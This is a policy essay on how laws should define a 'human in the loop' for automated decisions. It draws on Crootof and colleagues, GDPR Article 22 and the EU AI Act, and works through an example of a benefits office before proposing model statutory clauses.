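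A regulator who thinks only of the person handling the case will tend to regulate that person, who is limited by their skills, their resources and the software. The rule may also miss earlier steps in a decision, as Crootof and colleagues thought Article 22 did before the SCHUFA judgment interpreted it more broadly. Because a law that puts a person in the loop looks like a solution, politicians can pass one and leave alone the organisations that build and use the system.

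For example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. With no human involved at any step, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many people never checked. If they didn't reply, it accused them of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

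The cases that people reviewed may already have differed from the others, so these figures don't prove that review halved the error rate. Even if it did, 440 of every 1,000 accusations would still have been false. A rule about reviewers doesn't cover the people who designed such a system, or those who bought it and left it running.

Crootof and colleagues concede that a narrow definition is sometimes useful, because a regulator may have good reason to focus on one kind of person. They object to lawmakers who adopt one without noticing its drawbacks. In Article 22 the drawbacks seem acceptable, because without the narrow definition the right would protect nobody. A legislature can keep the narrow definition for that purpose and write other provisions for designers and trainers.

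### What the person is for

Suppose a benefits office pays an allowance to people whose illness or disability limits what they can do. It plans to use a model to estimate, from the claim form and medical records, whether each claimant qualifies, and legislators want a human in the loop. Crootof and colleagues would have the legislators start by deciding what that person is meant to do, and they list nine roles, which can overlap.

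| Role | What the person would do at the benefits office | What the person would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch results that are wrong, biased or unsuitable for this claimant | Evidence the model may have missed, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Stop the system or take over when it breaks down | An off switch, and a way to pay claimants without the system |
| Justificatory | Give claimants reasons | An accurate account of how the model reached its result |
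| Dignitary | Treat the claimant as a person and not as a set of data | Time to listen |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | Enough control to make the blame fair |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | Possibly nothing beyond being there |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A step that the software cannot skip |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might replace | A post |
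| Interface | Help claimants use the system and understand its results | Skill with both people and software |

Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains the result needs insight into the model but doesn't need to be able to change anything. The other entries in the last column are based on the same reasoning.

Correction includes adjusting for cases that a model's assumptions don't fit, as well as fixing plain mistakes. A model of medical risk may assume that a patient can have a blood transfusion, which is reasonable for most people but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate. *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending by Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), proposes adding a role for handling special cases to the list of roles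 and broadening the understanding of resilience.

A person in an accountability role may have no real control and be there only to take the blame. The researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". A clause that requires only "human involvement" lets an office put someone in this position.

The roles of correction and accountability can also conflict, as they do in American rules on opioids. Many states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they prescribe or supply controlled drugs. Appriss, which created the algorithm, insists that its NarxCare score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis, so doctors are left to correct the score when it is wrong. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Researchers worry that the tool flags cancer patients as people who go from doctor to doctor for drugs, and the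 risk of prosecution gives the doctors best placed to notice such errors good reason not to report them.

The benefits office would have the same conflict if its managers disciplined caseworkers for awards that turned out to be wrong, but never for refusals the model had recommended. Legislators who want caseworkers to correct the model's errors would therefore have to protect those who override it in good faith.

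Legislators also tend to assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". People cope well with unusual circumstances, and software is fast and consistent, but the combination can just as easily be slow, erratic and insensitive to circumstances. Combining them also introduces faults that neither had alone, such as confusion about who is in control.

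Such a muddle contributed to a collision in 2017 that killed ten sailors on the American destroyer USS John McCain. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that manual mode turned off several safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering from one station to another by accident. The screen showed which station was in control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

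The captain's distrust of the system was reasonable, and so is a caseworker's distrust of a model that keeps making mistakes. But if the caseworker switches to a manual screen that leaves out the warning about missing medical records, the claimant may be worse off. A clause that requires a caseworker's involvement won't prevent this unless another provision requires someone to design the screen properly.

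### The decision, the deadline and the powers

Suppose the legislators choose correction because they want someone to catch wrongful refusals before claimants lose money. That choice determines much of the rest of the clause.

The clause should define the decision as each refusal, reduction or withdrawal of one person's allowance. If it refers to "the claims process" instead, the office can point to careful work on other people's claims. Full awards could go out automatically, since a claimant who gets everything they asked for has no wrongful refusal to correct. A partial award has to count as a refusal of the rest. The clause also needs to cover any earlier automated step that largely determines the result, or the office could buy a score from an outside company and have a caseworker sign the resulting decision.

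The deadline should be the moment the decision takes effect, and the clause should define that moment. For a new claim, it could be when the office sends the refusal. For someone who already receives the allowance, it could be the date of the first payment the office cuts, which might give a caseworker several weeks. If the legislators had chosen the justificatory role, the caseworker could get involved later, because a claimant can still use an explanation after a refusal.

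To correct refusals, a caseworker needs the medical evidence, enough knowledge to judge it, time, and authority to change the result. The clause should make the office responsible for providing these. If it reads only "the reviewer shall consider the medical evidence", a caseworker with 200 files a day may take the blame for skipping some of it.

Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators who don't want to choose a role for the human in the loop could make the system's designers or users declare one. An accurate declaration might earn lighter supervision, while a refusal or a false declaration could lead to a fine or a presumption of bad faith. A declaration could also help claimants in court, because an office that had said its caseworkers were there to correct errors would find it hard to argue later that ten seconds per file was enough.

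### Widening the term

None of this covers the engineer who built the model or the people who labelled old claims to train it. A legislature could try to include them by widening the definition of "human in the loop".

In its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, an expert group appointed by the European Commission used "human-in-the-loop" for the ability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. It used "human-on-the-loop" for the ability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system in operation. The second term covers both the engineer and the supervisor, although only the supervisor is watching when the system refuses a particular claim.

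Züger and colleagues go further and propose using "human in the loop" as an umbrella term for people's roles and interactions throughout a system's life, as long as these have "a significant impact on the quality of decision-making". To judge significance, they would consider how close the contribution is to the decision and how much the person could influence it.

Züger and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the threshold, and see this as productive because it makes everyone think about who matters in a given process. That is sensible for researchers, but a lender that has to decide today whether to offer a rejected borrower a review needs an answer. People may also disagree about what "quality" means. For a credit institution, Züger and colleagues describe a good decision as at least profitable, legally compliant and associated with low default rates, and add that other standards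 such as non-discrimination may matter too. A rejected borrower might rank these standards differently.

The wide definition would do the most damage in a law like Article 22, under which people lose rights if a human took part. The labellers' marks probably have a significant impact on the quality of the benefits office's decisions, so their work alone could make every refusal count as a human decision. A caseworker who read a file carefully and agreed with the model might not count as a human in the loop, because the result would have been the same without them.

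If a law gave duties to humans in the loop, the wide definition would be less harmful but still wouldn't help much. A labeller needs clear instructions and a way to report doubtful examples, while a caseworker needs time and authority, so a legislature would have to write separate duties for them. The wide definition is more useful to an auditor who wants a list of people to interview.

### Separate duties for designers and trainers

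The alternative is to keep the term narrow and give designers and trainers separate duties that apply whether or not anyone reviews individual cases.

American safety regulators have done this for decades. Crootof and colleagues describe railway rules under which the designers of automatic train controls must allow for an operator's limited memory and ability to take in information. The rules place urgent information in the centre of the operator's view and limit a display to seven colours. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that someone can later compare them with experience. The nuclear regulator keeps its regulations general and puts the detail in a 563-page guide. The medical device regulator is less specific, partly because the people who use the devices vary so much.

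Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that rules as detailed as those for trains may not be worthwhile for software that can't kill anyone. But a benefits office could easily write down its assumptions, such as that caseworkers will catch half of the model's mistakes, and an auditor could then check whether they do.

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers and deployers. Article 14 requires providers to design and develop these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Other articles require providers to manage risks and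 to govern their training data, including how people label it. These rules cover the work of engineers and labellers through their employers, so nobody has to call them humans in the loop.

Under the EU AI Act, the benefits office would be a deployer and its vendor would be the provider. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), the office could also take on a provider's duties if it substantially modified the system or turned a tool meant for something else to a high-risk use. A recital to the Act says that the definition of an AI system should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. An official who set a simple income limit for the allowance would therefore probably have no duties under the Act, even if the limit was a bad one.

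The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were mostly due in August 2026, but an amending regulation has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's main list, such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for the rest. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties, including human oversight, stay the same for the listed uses. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

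### What the final AI Act fixed

Crootof and colleagues used the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act as an example of how not to regulate these systems. The final text clearly addresses one of their main objections. Under the draft, an organisation using a high-risk system had no oversight duties of its own beyond following the provider's instructions. A recital said that overseers should have competence, training and authority, but no article required them. Article 26(2) of the final text requires all three.

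It doesn't cover the working conditions that Crootof and colleagues mentioned, such as fatigue, overstimulation and how long someone stays on watch. A court might interpret "support" to include some of these.

Their broadest objection was that the draft divided duties between those who build a system and those who use it, so nobody was responsible for how the person and the machine worked together. The final Act keeps that division, so the objection still stands. Laux and Ruschemeier find the same weakness in the Act's treatment of automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system. But the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, and it depends on individual motivation and the organisation of the work as well as on the system's design. A vendor that puts a warning on the caseworker's screen still can't reduce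 the caseworker's 200 files a day.

Crootof and colleagues also feared that the draft's long list of things an overseer must be able to do would overload that person or set them up for blame. Article 14 still has such a list, which runs from spotting anomalies to stopping the system. Crootof and colleagues also criticised letting providers assess their own compliance, which most providers of listed systems still do.

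Their last question was how anyone could verify that an overseer was protecting something as contested as fairness. Article 27 partly addresses this by requiring public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it and to describe how they will oversee it, but it does not provide a way to measure whether the oversight works.

### Why compliance may not satisfy Article 22

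The benefits office could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still make solely automated decisions. According to Baum and Laux, Article 14 calls for a person on the loop, who is prepared to monitor the system and step in but need not take part in each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, is about whether a person took part in the particular decision at issue.

Suppose the office appoints a well-trained overseer who studies patterns in the refusals on a dashboard and can suspend the system at once. On Tuesday the system refuses 300 claims, and the overseer opens none of the files because nothing looks unusual. This may be the oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, but nobody considered any of the 300 claimants. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights in place, so the office needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, and the claimants are entitled to the safeguards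 that go with it.

The reverse is also possible. A caseworker who properly considers every refusal takes those decisions outside Article 22, but may never notice that the model has started refusing twice as many claims from one town. The office would still need an overseer to watch for such changes.

Baum and Laux prefer the standard in Article 14 because Article 22, as worded, requires only that a human was present. The difference is smaller in practice than they suggest, because the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines already rule out rubber-stamping. The remaining difference is that Article 22 protects each claimant's chance of being considered, while Article 14 protects everyone from a system that goes wrong, so a legislature that cares about both needs both rules.

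### Making the office justify the system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making links human involvement to the level of risk. The 2021 version, cited by Green (2022) in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, required federal agencies with high-risk systems to have people intervene during the process and make the final decision. Agencies could issue low-impact decisions without direct human involvement. They also had to assess a system's impact in advance, so some duties fell on those who commissioned it.

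This approach puts caseworkers where mistakes would do the most harm. Its weakness is that the agency rates the impact of its own system, and a lower rating saves it the cost of the caseworkers. Canada has amended the directive since 2021, so anyone borrowing from it should start with the current text.

Green thinks such policies rely too much on the reviewer. None of the 41 he examined required an agency to test in advance whether people could work effectively with the algorithm. He also argues that human oversight protects the wrong people, because vendors and agency leaders can praise an algorithm when it works and blame its operators when it fails.

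In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The police department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective may well have been careless, but the department's leaders chose to give detectives such a system.

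Green would replace this reliance on reviewers with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. An agency first has to write a justification for its plan to use an algorithm. Some uses would be banned, however accurate the algorithm. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task, given what is at stake. Software can do most or all of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, they also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

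Caseworkers at the benefits office need almost no discretion to check whether a claimant lives in the area, but they need a good deal to judge how far someone with a variable illness can walk. The office would therefore have to show that its model helped them judge this. It would run experiments, first with members of the public and then with caseworkers, and plan how to monitor them afterwards. Everyone would assume that human oversight didn't work unless the evidence showed otherwise.

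In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. The departments must publish a report on the technology, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting.

This proposal is valuable because it puts the people who choose a system on record before anything goes wrong. If the model later refused thousands of valid claims, the office's leaders would have to explain why they had thought it suitable, and could not just blame a caseworker. The proposal would be harder to apply to a private lender, which has no council to approve its plans. If the vendor retrains the model every month, it is also unclear when the office needs fresh approval. Even a thorough approval process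 cannot detect that the model has misread one claimant's records, so the proposal works best alongside a rule about individual decisions.

### Three clauses for the benefits office

Legislators still have to write that rule. Suppose they are considering three versions, each of which would take a refusal outside the law on solely automated decisions:

- if any person was involved in the system
- if a person was involved in the decision
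- if a person was able to change the decision before it took effect.

The claimant has an illness that flares up for weeks at a time. His hospital appointments happened to fall in good weeks, so the records make him look healthier than he is. A letter from his family doctor explains this, but the model doesn't use letters, and the office refuses his claim.

The table covers each person separately, assuming that nobody else's work counts. If that person qualifies under the clause, the office can call the refusal a human decision.

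| Person | "Involved in the system" | "Involved in the decision" | "Able to change the decision" | Should the person count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built the model | Yes | Probably not | Only with access to the live system | No |
| Labeller who marked old claims | Yes | No | No | No |
| Clerk who scanned the form | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| Medical assessor who examined the man and scored his mobility, but could not alter the result | Yes | Yes | No | For the score, but not for the rest of the refusal |
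| Trainee who read the file but could only press "confirm" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor who could have stopped the refusal but never opened the file | Yes | Arguably | Yes | No |
| Caseworker who read the file and the letter and had power to award the allowance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeals officer who read the file a month later | Arguably | Arguably | No | Only for the appeal |

The clause about the system is useless because it counts the engineer and the labeller as humans in the loop, which makes every refusal a human decision. The office could dismiss all its caseworkers without changing the claimants' legal position.

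"Involved in the decision" is close to the definition Crootof and colleagues used, and it excludes the labeller well enough. But it includes the trainee, who may have read the doctor's letter without being able to act on it. It also has no deadline, so the office could argue that the decision wasn't final until the appeals officer had confirmed it.

The clause about being able to change the decision excludes the trainee and the appeals officer. It wrongly includes the supervisor, who had the power to help the man but never knew he existed. Read literally, it also includes an engineer with a password to the live system. It excludes the medical assessor, although the assessor met the man and asked how far he could walk. If the man disputes the mobility score, he is disputing a person's judgement. The assessor's score is best treated as a separate decision, as the method of working back from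 the outcome would suggest.

A better clause would combine the deadline and the power with a requirement that the person actually considers the case:

> A refusal is solely automated unless, before it takes effect, a person with the competence, time and authority to change the outcome considers the claimant's case, including relevant evidence that the system did not use. The office must be able to show that this happened. A person does not meet this test merely by designing, training or configuring the system, entering data, or holding an unused power to intervene.

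Only the caseworker counts as a human in the loop for the refusal as a whole. The assessor would count as one for the mobility score if they were free to decide it. "Considers" is hard to prove, so the clause puts the burden of proof on the office, whose logs and tests of its reviewers provide the best evidence.

The engineer and the labeller need a second clause:

> The duties of those who design, train, supply or choose the system apply whether or not a person considers individual cases.

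Without it, a vendor could argue that the caseworkers were there to catch its mistakes. The GDPR's rule on impact assessments already works this way.

The man with the variable illness needs the clause about refusals, because a caseworker who reads the letter can give him the allowance this week. But if the labellers marked down old claims from people with similar illnesses because their records also showed mostly good weeks, the model will keep recommending refusals for such people, and the next caseworker may be less careful. The second clause keeps the vendor responsible for testing the model on claims like theirs, and the office's leaders responsible for asking for the results before they buy it.
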